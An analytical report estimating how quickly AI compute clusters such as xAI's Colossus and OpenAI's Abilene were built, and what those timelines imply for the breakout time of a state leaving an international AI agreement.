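Colossus needs a large amount of cabling. *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* (Kennedy, 2024) describes a tour sponsored by the server maker Supermicro. Each rack holds eight servers with eight GPUs each, and each server has nine network connections, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has about 1,560 racks and 112,500 server connections. The network's three layers of switches need many more cables between them. Workers cut each fiber to length and labeled it.

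Training can start once some of the racks pass their tests. A job on the whole cluster is much harder, because failures are more frequent in larger clusters. Suppose each GPU, together with its share of the servers and cables, fails once every five years on average. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs would then have a failure about every two days, and a cluster of 100,000 would have more than two an hour. Before a long job on all the chips is practical, engineers have to find the weakest parts and set up the software to recover quickly from failures.

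Some problems appear only at large scale. When thousands of GPUs pause together to exchange results and then start computing again, their power use drops and jumps within milliseconds. Kennedy reported that these swings strained Colossus enough that the team added Tesla Megapack batteries to absorb them.

Smaller installations run into trouble too. Nvidia helped the Japanese company SoftBank install 510 servers with eight B200 GPUs each, or 4,080 GPUs, in two clusters. The site was short of power, so engineers had to run some tests during off-hours. When network parts caused connection problems in the first cluster, the engineers borrowed parts from the second.

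Nvidia says large AI systems typically take more than six months to install and claims that its specialists can reduce this to three weeks. Both figures come from an internal analysis, and Nvidia sells the installation service, so it benefits from making the usual wait look long.

### What the 122, 19 and 92 days measure

Musk announced on July 22, 2024, that training had started that morning, according to *xAI Activates 'Project Colossus' in Memphis with 100K H100 GPUs* (Converge Digest, 2024). On September 2, he wrote that xAI had brought the 100,000-chip cluster online over the weekend, adding, "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days" (Hetzner, *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*, 2024). He did not specify what counted as the start.

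Musk's 122 days started between May 1 and May 3 if they ended that weekend, or on March 22 if they ended on July 22. Early May is more likely, because Musk gave the figure when he announced that the full cluster was online. It also fits Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, which dates the start of construction to April 24, when workers added a road at the site. That was 131 days before September 2, only nine more than Musk's figure.

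If construction began in April, xAI must have selected the Memphis site by then, not in June as Hetzner wrote. The choice probably became public in June. Planning probably began before the 122 days. Converge Digest counted them from the project's conception, but Musk had not claimed that.

Nvidia (2024) counted the 19 days from when the first rack rolled onto the floor until training began. If training began on July 22, the first rack arrived around July 3. Huang, however, said in an interview that the period started with the decision to go ahead. HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years* called the 19-day figure a little misleading because it covers only the time from hardware setup to first use.

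Installing the whole Colossus cluster took about 60 days, counting from the first rack in early July to Musk's announcement that all 100,000 GPUs were online.

xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* reports that the company doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in 92 days. If the count started on September 2, 2024, the expansion was complete on December 3. But Epoch AI dates the 200,000 chips to February 17, 2025, 168 days after September 2. On that day, xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs.

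The two dates may mark different events. xAI could have counted only the physical installation, or started its count later in the autumn. Nvidia wrote on October 28 that the doubling was under way, so a 92-day count that began by then would have ended by January 28. The extra chips also included H200s. Epoch AI counts 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s in the doubled cluster.

| Period | Start | End | Basis |
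|---|---|---|---|
| 122 days | Probably early May 2024 | 100,000 GPUs online, around September 1 | Musk's statement |
| 19 days | First rack on the floor, about July 3 | Training began, July 22 | Nvidia's statement |
| About 60 days | First rack on the floor, about July 3 | 100,000 GPUs online, around September 1 | Calculated |
| 92 days | Not stated | 200,000 GPUs, no date given | xAI's statement |

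### How many chips had power in July

Most of the 100,000 GPUs in the cluster Musk described in his July post probably could not run yet. Epoch AI estimates that 100,000 H100s at Colossus, with their servers and network, need 139 megawatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, not counting cooling.

The grid supplied far less than that at first. Accounts range from 8 megawatts in July to the 15 megawatts that R&D World reported. The local substation could deliver up to 50 megawatts, which xAI expected to have by August.

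| Power for computing | H100s it could run at full load |
|---|---|
| 8–15 megawatts (early grid supply) | 6,000–11,000 |
| 35 megawatts (Epoch AI's estimate for August 11) | 25,000 |
| 50 megawatts (grid supply expected by August) | 36,000 |
| 139 megawatts (Epoch AI's estimate for September 2) | 100,000 |

xAI used generators to supplement the 50 megawatts it got from the grid. Running all 100,000 chips at full load required at least 89 megawatts from the generators, plus power for cooling.

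No public source gives the number of GPUs running on July 22. Epoch AI's estimate for August 11 matches one of the cluster's four 25,000-GPU halls, so the first job three weeks earlier probably used a quarter of the cluster or less. The 19 days show how soon a company can start training on part of a cluster, not on all 100,000 chips.

The evidence for September 2 is weaker than the exact date suggests. Epoch AI combines satellite images with company disclosures, so its figure of 100,000 may simply repeat Musk's announcement. Kennedy, the only outside witness among these sources, found all four halls running when he visited later that year, but his visit was sponsored and needed approval from Musk and his team.

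If Epoch AI's two estimates are correct, xAI brought 75,000 GPUs into service in 22 days, or about 3,400 a day. That rate is possible if many racks were already in place and lacked only power or cooling. Nvidia says its specialists can install thousands of GPUs a day.

### What xAI had in place

xAI says it was told to expect a 24-month build, and R&D World reported quotes of 18 to 24 months for new construction. xAI avoided most of that wait by using a former Electrolux appliance factory, which already had a large floor area and an industrial power connection. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, also helped speed up approvals.

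xAI leased generators and about a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States instead of waiting for permanent equipment. Other companies could do the same, but the country had enough mobile cooling for at most four projects of this size at once.

xAI also had unusually good access to chips. According to Hetzner, it took GPUs that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company. Supermicro and Dell both supplied racks, and Supermicro had shown a prototype of its liquid-cooled server in late 2023. Nvidia worked on the project directly and calls itself one of the cluster's two builders.

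The H100 had first shipped about 21 months before training began at Colossus and 23 months before Musk announced the full cluster. Since mid-2023, Nvidia had been selling roughly enough H100s each month to fill a cluster of that size, so chip production alone does not explain why none appeared until 2024.

The rest of the 23 months was mostly a wait for a buyer with enough money and a suitable building. Musk did not announce xAI until July 2023, and the company raised $6 billion in May 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the first 100,000-GPU cluster cost $5.3 billion.

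### Colossus 2

xAI's second Memphis site is a better test of how quickly a company can install a newer chip, because it uses Nvidia's Blackwell racks. xAI bought a warehouse of one million square feet there on March 7, 2025, according to Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis. By August 22 they counted 119 chillers outside, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of equipment.

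They wrote that xAI had built in six months what took Oracle, the construction company Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. This compares only buildings and cooling, and they noted that GPUs start running some time after a data center is ready for them.

At Colossus 2 that took about two more months. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that on September 8 the site had 121 chillers, but workers had not fully connected the gas turbines that would power it. The turbines looked connected on October 19. Epoch AI matches that date to the first cluster described in SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The S-1 covers xAI because the two companies have merged. It lists about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 megawatts of computing power.

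The project therefore took about 226 days from the warehouse purchase to the first large cluster. That is longer than Colossus took, but the new cluster had 2.8 times as much computing power. Ontiveros and colleagues cite a post by Musk showing that some racks were in place in July, so those racks may have waited up to three months for enough power.

Colossus 2 had about 110,000 Blackwell GPUs running within 12 months of the first production shipments, despite early faults in GB200 racks. The comparable time for the H100 was 23 months. xAI and its suppliers had already built one large cluster, and buyers had ordered Blackwell in large numbers from the start.

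Later additions at Colossus 2 went faster:

| Date | GPUs installed (estimate) | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | 110,000 | 239 megawatts |
| April 6, 2026 | 220,000 | 490 megawatts |
| June 15, 2026 | At least 440,000 | 946 megawatts |

The last step added at least 220,000 GPUs in 70 days, or about 44 racks a day. The true rate was probably lower, because the dates are when Epoch AI observed the site, and xAI may have begun installing the racks well before April 6.

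Musk's announcement was much less reliable than these records. On January 17, 2026, he said Colossus 2 was operational and called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster. 3DTested reported that satellite images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, and Epoch AI estimated that computing equipment at the site was using 239 megawatts that week. The site approached a gigawatt about five months later.

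xAI got much of its power by putting turbines across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators temporarily allowed it to run them for up to 12 months without a permit. This saved time but created a legal risk. In April 2026 civil rights and environmental groups sued over the turbines, and in May the NAACP asked a court for an emergency order to shut them down. xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them, according to Cleanview. A cluster that depends on temporary power can therefore lose capacity after its chips are working.

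### Abilene and other large sites

Abilene is the most advanced site in Stargate, a $500 billion data center project that OpenAI is building with Oracle and SoftBank. Construction began in the second quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The site will have eight buildings, each with 50,000 Blackwell GPUs.

Epoch AI dates the first working capacity, about one building's worth of GPUs, to September 26, 2025. A second building's worth followed by December 24. Epoch AI estimated in an April 2026 report that four buildings were running, but its data table doesn't reach that level until May 23, so these dates can be off by a month or more.

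| Site | Starting point | Construction began | First large cluster | Time taken | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | Empty factory | April 24, 2024 | September 2, 2024 | About 4 months | 100,000 H100s |
| Colossus 2 | Existing warehouse | February 28, 2025 | October 19, 2025 | Just under 8 months | 110,000 in GB200 racks |
| Abilene | New buildings | Second quarter of 2024 | September 26, 2025 | 15–18 months | About 50,000 Blackwells |

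The existing buildings probably saved xAI a lot of time, but three sites are too few to say how much. xAI also leased equipment and accepted more legal risk than many companies would.

Construction at Abilene was slow, but it began at least four months before Nvidia started production shipments of Blackwell, so it did not necessarily cause a long wait between chip shipments and a working cluster. The first building was running within 11 months of the start of those shipments. A company that knows which chips are coming can build data centers while the chips are still in development.

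Other Stargate sites have similar construction schedules. Builders started work at the Shackelford County and Milam County sites in Texas in the third quarter of 2025 and planned to hand over the first buildings about 12 to 15 months later, in late 2026. Handover means only that the building is complete. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will use on-site gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

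Some sites fill slowly after they open. Epoch AI estimates that the cloud company CoreWeave's data center in Denton, Texas, had computing power equivalent to about 7,800 H100s at the end of May 2025, 40,000 at the end of December and 130,000 on February 23, 2026. The site took almost nine months to grow from its first few thousand H100 equivalents to a cluster somewhat larger than the original Colossus. These estimates do not show whether the chips or the building caused the wait.

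### Limits of the construction records

Epoch AI's dates are useful for measuring whole projects but less useful for measuring installation. When Epoch AI sees a finished roof, it assumes that the data center will start operating 150 days later, unless power or cooling is still missing. Those 150 days are meant to cover interior work, rack installation and networking, so installation times calculated from the resulting dates would partly reflect Epoch AI's assumption.

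The estimates also depend heavily on the cooling equipment seen in satellite images. Actual cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the modeled figure, though Epoch AI found errors of at most a factor of 1.5 where it could compare the two.

By July 2025 xAI had added 30,000 Blackwell GPUs to the original Colossus, and Epoch AI estimated the site's computing power at 276,000 H100 equivalents. The estimate fell to 209,000 in September because xAI had removed some chillers, then returned to 276,000 in November. xAI may have kept all its chips in the building throughout, so the changes in the estimate may not reflect changes in the number of chips installed.

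Sudden jumps in the data can be equally misleading. Epoch AI's table shows no working capacity on May 10, 2025, at the Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic, and the equivalent of 300,000 H100s on June 23. Amazon probably installed those chips over a longer period and Epoch AI found evidence for them later.

Companies also define "operational" differently. Some consider a site operational when it first draws power, and others when a computing cluster first comes online. Colossus 2 would have reached the first milestone well before the second if xAI powered up some of its July racks before the main turbines were ready.

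A company can avoid installation by renting a cluster that already works. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement to use all of the original Colossus, with more than 220,000 GPUs, and expected access within the month. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic began using it by June 1. If so, Anthropic gained more GPUs than the first Colossus installation provided, in less than half the time that installation took, but the agreement did not add to the world's supply of working chips.

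### Factory-built containers

Nvidia now wants to move much of the installation work into factories. In October 2026 it announced DSX POD, a reference design for modular data centers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says AI Factory Deployment Could Take As Little As 14 Days* (2026). On December 1 it named Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, as the first company to build containers to this design, at a plant in Houston.

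Each container will hold seven Rubin racks, or 504 GPUs. Foxconn will assemble the servers and cooling equipment and test them before delivery. Nvidia claims this can cut installation from about six months to as little as 14 days, 박 reported.

The 14 days start when the equipment reaches a site that is ready for it, according to 界面's *英伟达将携手鸿海在美生产模块化AI计算单元，预计明年年初交付* (2026). They do not include getting permits, preparing the ground, bringing in power and cooling water, or the off-site work of making the chips and assembling the containers. Foxconn expects to deliver the first containers in early 2027, so there is no measured result yet.

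The best conventional installations are already close to the 14-day target. xAI began training 19 days after its first ordinary rack arrived, so meeting the target would have saved only five days. Containers could save more time at companies that lack xAI's experience and close support from Nvidia, if those companies do now need six months for installation.

A large cluster would also take longer than 14 days to deliver. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fill 199 containers. Foxconn plans to produce nearly 500 racks a month in Houston, and at that rate filling the order would take almost three months. If each rack draws at least as much power as a Blackwell rack (125 kilowatts), the site would need more than 170 megawatts ready before the last containers arrive. Engineers would then have to connect the containers and test them as a single cluster.

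Orbital Industries, which is working with Nvidia on modular data centers, promises deployment within 24 weeks of an order, compared with 24 to 36 months for a traditional project (Salivio, 2026, *Orbital Industries teams with NVIDIA on faster AI data centres*). This is 12 times Nvidia's 14 days, partly because Orbital starts counting earlier and includes factory work. Both figures are targets from companies with something to sell.

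The time containers save depends on what else the site is waiting for. If preparing a site takes 12 months and installation then takes six, cutting installation to 14 days shortens the project from 18 months to about 12.5. At Colossus 2, faster installation would probably have saved little time, because xAI had racks in place in July and was still connecting turbines in September.

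## What the timelines imply for a state that leaves an AI agreement

A state that already makes accelerators and has a data center ready could have 100,000 of them running about four months after it leaves an agreement. If its factories had been making other chips, it would probably need about 13 months. If it used a new design that turned out to have a fault, it would need about 16 months. These estimates come mostly from commercial launches, and the true times could plausibly be a third shorter or almost twice as long.

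### Which part of breakout time the launches cover

The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear arms control, where it usually means the time a country would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep that time at a year or more. The estimate excludes the additional time needed to build the bomb itself.

Breakout time for AI is how long a state would need, after leaving or breaking an agreement, to reach whatever the agreement forbade. Accelerator launches are evidence only of how long it takes to get from the first AI wafers to a working cluster, not of how long a government takes to decide, a chip factory takes to build, or researchers take to train a dangerous model once the cluster works. Some of these periods overlap, since researchers can prepare a training run while the wafers are still in the factory.

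A state may also already own enough chips for the work the agreement bans. If it expels the inspectors from its data centers, it can start that work almost at once, and the time needed to make more chips hardly matters. That time becomes important when the agreement has kept the state's existing stock small or has put it where other states can disable it.

### What the proposals assume

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The coalition would track new chips through the supply chain and bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one place outside a monitored site.

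Even 1,000 new accelerators could break those rules. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second with the 16-bit numbers common in training. If 1,000 of them ran at 40 percent of that speed, they would perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and pass the limit in 29 days. A cluster of 100,000 would pass it in about seven hours. A model trained past the limit would not necessarily be dangerous. DeepSeek's R1, for example, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows.

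Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that their plan makes breakout time too short because it lets countries keep their chips. If countries dismantled the chips and the supply chain, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce it would be enough.

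Chip factories are a longer-lasting problem than AI chips, which are useful for only a few years. A country could join an agreement, build up its own chip industry, then withdraw and keep the factories. For this reason, one draft treaty presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members but not for sales of the machines that make them.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), auditors in the chip factories would check that all new chips go to data centers that both countries can inspect.

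The plan's main timing estimates, which Alexander also reports, are for secret projects. The planners expect the two countries to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and calculate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A state that left openly could move much faster, because it could use its factories and all the chips on its territory.

The planners also think an open breakdown is more likely than a successful secret project. They estimate about a 50 percent chance that the deal collapses or seriously weakens before 2040, and about a 10 percent chance that a secret project surpasses top human experts undetected by then.

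If the agreement openly breaks down, Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction," in which each side's data centers are deliberately vulnerable to the other. One idea is to put Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that vulnerability does not necessarily produce stability. If the arrangement worked, a state that left would lose much of its existing computing power, so the time it needed to make new chips would matter far more.

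An essay from September 2026 uses the Iran nuclear agreement as a model and proposes a breakout time of two to three years. It defines breakout time as the time needed to reach dangerous capability, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help or help someone attack people with a biological weapon. The long breakout time allows for error. If an estimate of three years turned out to be one year, governments could still respond, but an estimate of one year might turn out to be four months, which could be too short. An agreement could lengthen breakout time by limiting chips, destroying the most capable models, or doing some of both.

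Verification tools are also unfinished. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville) expects that if a treaty paused training now, data centers would probably have to close, with inspectors and satellites checking compliance. The chips would still be in those buildings, so a state that left the treaty could restart them much sooner than it could make new ones.

### The inputs

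The three cases below assume that the state has the machines, memory and electricity it needs, and that a data center is ready when the racks arrive. They use observed durations and output rates where available.

| Input | Fast | Middle | Slow | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing a line that made other chips | 0 weeks | 6 weeks | 13 weeks | Slow: H20 restart; middle: guess |
| Wafer processing | 14 weeks | 17 weeks | 20 weeks | Industry figures |
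| Finished wafer to finished accelerator | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | 14 weeks | Epoch AI |
| Server and rack assembly | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 6 weeks | Guesses |
| Installation after the last rack arrives | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | Nvidia's 14-day target, Colossus, Rubin |
| Tape-out to first silicon | 17 weeks | 21 weeks | 27 weeks | Middle: Rubin; others: normal production times |
| Finding the fault and designing a fix | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 13 weeks | Guesses; Rubin's bring-up took about 8 |
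| Respin to working accelerators | 12 weeks | 19 weeks | 31 weeks | Blackwell; metal-layer respin; full respin |
| Steady output, chips a week | 17,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | Rubin; assumption; Huawei's SuperPoDs |
| Weekly growth in output, chips a week | 1,000 | 660 | 370 | Rubin; H100; Trainium2 |

The growth rates assume that output rises steadily from zero. Rubin reached about 16,600 GPUs a week within 17 weeks of its first sales, so its weekly output grew by about 1,000 GPUs each week. The H100 took about 35 weeks to reach 23,000 a week, so its weekly output grew by about 660. Amazon connected 500,000 Trainium2 chips in about a year, which implies that the number it connected per week grew by about 370 each week.

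The calculations use the formulas for steady and growing output from the account of fabrication times. One end of each range combines all the fast values and the other combines all the slow ones, so the true figure is unlikely to be at either end.

### A running line and a finished site

A state that withdraws while its factory is making a proven accelerator doesn't have to wait for new wafers. At 10,000 chips a week, the first 100,000 would all come from wafers the factory had started before the withdrawal.

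The line would finish 1,000 chips in less than a day. Assembly and installation would take three weeks each, so the first 1,000 would be running after about six weeks, with a range of four to ten. The line would need 10 weeks to finish 100,000 chips, so the first 100,000 would be running after 16 weeks, with a range of 10 to 30.

A larger producer could supply the chips even sooner. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, or about 113,000 a week on average, so a state that controlled all of that production would have the chips within a week. Most of the delay would come from assembly and installation, and server makers might struggle to handle so many chips at once.

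This case can arise only if the agreement lets factories keep making accelerators, as Plan A and the draft by Scher and colleagues do.

### A proven design on a line that made other chips

Suppose instead that the factory had been making phone processors on a process also suitable for accelerators. When the state withdraws, it has a working accelerator design but no accelerators on the production line.

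Preparing the line takes six weeks, wafer processing takes 17, and packaging and testing take ten. Assembly and installation add six more, for a total of 39 weeks. Output then has to grow from zero. Producing the first 1,000 chips adds about two weeks, for a total of 41 weeks (range 27 to 59), while producing the first 100,000 adds about 17, for a total of 56 weeks (range 40 to 80).

Two real cases suggest that these figures are reasonable. One is Huang's forecast that restarting the H20 would take nine months, or 39 weeks. That is six weeks longer than the middle estimate of 33 weeks for a finished accelerator, but his forecast may be too long.

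Blackwell's move to Arizona is a closer match because TSMC took a proven design to a different factory. Nvidia announced in April 2025 that production had started there, and the first US-made Blackwell wafer was finished in October (White, 2025, *Nvidia's First U.S.-Made Blackwell Wafer Marks a Milestone in AI Manufacturing*). Those six months are about nine weeks longer than wafer processing normally takes, and the extra time is within the range assumed for preparing a line. But both dates come from publicity events, and the Arizona factory was already running the right family of processes.

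### A new design that needs one respin

The timeline for a new design starts at tape-out, so it leaves out the design work, which can take years. The first chips come back after 21 weeks. Engineers then need eight weeks to find a fault and design a fix, and the factory needs another 19 to deliver working accelerators with new wiring. Assembly and installation bring the total to 54 weeks, not counting the time needed to increase output.

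The first 1,000 chips would be running after about 56 weeks (range 38 to 83) and the first 100,000 after about 71 (range 51 to 104). Blackwell is a useful check because it had a fault of this kind. It took about a year from its probable tape-out to production shipments, compared with 48 weeks in this case.

| Starting point | First 1,000 chips running | First 100,000 chips running |
|---|---|---|
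| Proven accelerator already in production | 6 weeks (4–10) | 16 weeks (10–30) |
| Proven design, line that made other chips | 41 weeks (27–59) | 56 weeks (40–80) |
| New design, one respin | 56 weeks (38–83) | 71 weeks (51–104) |

The middle estimates are all under two years, so manufacturing delay alone could not provide the margin called for in the September essay. The rest would have to come from research and training, and only work that the state can't do while it waits for chips would add to the total delay.

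Lacking a data center would delay a state most in the first case. xAI took about four months to set one up in an empty factory with leased equipment, which is as long as the first case takes in total. In the other two cases, a state could convert a building while the chips were in production, but new construction on the scale of Abilene takes 15 to 18 months and could still cause a delay.

### How much warning remains at each step

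Breakout time equals warning time only if other states notice at the start. In the second case, the warning left before 100,000 chips are running depends on which event inspectors detect first:

| First event that inspectors detect | Week | Warning left |
|---|---|---|
| The factory starts preparing the line | 0 | 56 weeks |
| The first AI wafers start | 6 | 50 weeks |
| The first AI wafers are complete | 23 | 33 weeks |
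| The first accelerators leave packaging | 33 | 23 weeks |
| The first racks reach the data center | 36 | 20 weeks |
| The first 1,000 chips are running | 41 | 15 weeks |

Auditors inside the chip factory would give other states at least 30 weeks more warning than inspectors who only watch data centers. They could recognize accelerators fairly easily, because accelerators differ from phone chips in their large amounts of HBM and their circuits for multiplying matrices. Inspectors at memory factories might notice even earlier, because a state has to obtain HBM before it can start packaging accelerators.

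A notice period would also help. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. A similar rule for AI would nearly double the warning in the first case, from 16 weeks to 29, if the state let inspectors stay until the notice expired. However, a state that wanted to move quickly could ignore the rule.

### Why a state might be faster

Commercial timelines may overstate how long a state that leaves an agreement would take to deploy new accelerators in volume, because companies have to satisfy customers and make a profit. A government in a hurry could accept a low yield, skip customer testing and put AI wafers ahead of everything else.

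Blackwell supports the point about yield. Its fault reduced the number of usable chips without changing how the good ones worked, so a state could still have used those. In the third case, skipping the respin and the search for the fault would save 27 weeks. If usable output then grew half as fast, the first 1,000 chips would be running after about 30 weeks instead of 56, and the first 100,000 after about 52 instead of 71.

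To save that much time, the state would have to order production wafers before testing a single chip. It would lose all of those wafers if a fault stopped the chip from working. Poor yield in packaging would also use up scarce memory.

Skipping customers would save less time. Measured from the finished design, Microsoft had its own Maia 200 running only a month or two sooner than Nvidia's Rubin, if it was sooner at all. The three cases already exclude customer sampling, so there is no further time to subtract for it.

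Giving wafers priority in the factory helps most when the order is small. At 40 good dies per wafer, 1,000 two-die accelerators need about 50 wafers, which fit in two lots. If a factory could process these lots in 50 days, which is Rapidus's unproven target for normal lots, the first 1,000 accelerators in the second case would take about 31 weeks instead of 41.

A state might manage something similar for 100,000 chips by stopping other production, which would shorten the queues at each machine. Those chips would need 5,000 wafers, about half a week of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity at the end of 2025. But the dies would have to wait for packaging, memory and racks, so output might not grow faster than it did for Nvidia.

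Stored parts could save more time than priority, as they did for Huawei in 2025. A state with enough logic dies and memory could skip the line preparation and wafer processing in the second case, which would cut the estimate for 100,000 chips from 56 weeks to about 33. If the parties to an agreement counted only finished accelerators, they would therefore overestimate the warning time.

### Why a state might be slower

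Every fast launch relied on suppliers in several countries. Nvidia had 150 partners for Rubin in Taiwan alone and bought the system's memory from two South Korean companies. Nvidia also worked directly on building xAI's Colossus. A state that broke an agreement could lose access to foreign parts, memory and repair services just as it tried to raise output. Its accelerators would then take longer to reach volume deployment than commercial timelines indicate.

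Friedman argues that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the equipment makers have their own interests and leverage, and so challenges Plan A's assumption that other countries would readily join. The argument also applies to a state that leaves, because it would need suppliers to keep selling to it while other governments pressed them to stop.

No country has the whole supply chain at the leading edge. Taiwan has the best logic factories and packaging lines but imports most of its HBM and chipmaking machines. The United States designs most accelerators, yet TSMC had to send the first Blackwell wafers it made in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging. China is closest to having every stage at home, but its chips are slower.

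Huawei is the best test of this objection. It still ships accelerators in large numbers despite export controls, so losing foreign suppliers doesn't necessarily stop production. But the test is imperfect because Huawei has a stock of foreign parts.

The effect of a memory shortage depends on how many chips the state wants. At the rate SemiAnalysis expected China's CXMT to make HBM in 2026, CXMT would need less than two days to make enough for a thousand 910Cs, 21 weeks for 100,000, and four years for a million. The 21 weeks is only slightly more than the 17 weeks the second case allows for production to grow. Losing imported memory would therefore hardly delay China's first large cluster, but it would prevent China from quickly matching the output of a company like Nvidia.

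The effect of losing tool servicing is harder to estimate because none of the launches involved a leading-edge factory that had to raise output without any. Chip factories rely on spare parts and engineers from equipment makers, which are mostly in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. A stock of spare parts would probably last long enough to make the first 1,000 chips. Making 100,000 takes months longer, so more machines would break down.

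Even a state that kept all its suppliers might find no spare manufacturing capacity to buy. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that chip manufacturing is becoming the tightest limit on new AI computing, whereas power for data centers was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025. A state could still divert capacity from other products at factories within its borders, but not at factories abroad.

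China's dependence on foreign suppliers may also shrink. It has drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of AI data centers with 80 percent domestic chips, according to James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*. The target date is 2028, though limited chip output could delay the network. If the plan succeeds, China would have running production lines and finished sites, so the 16-week case would fit China better than the 56-week one.
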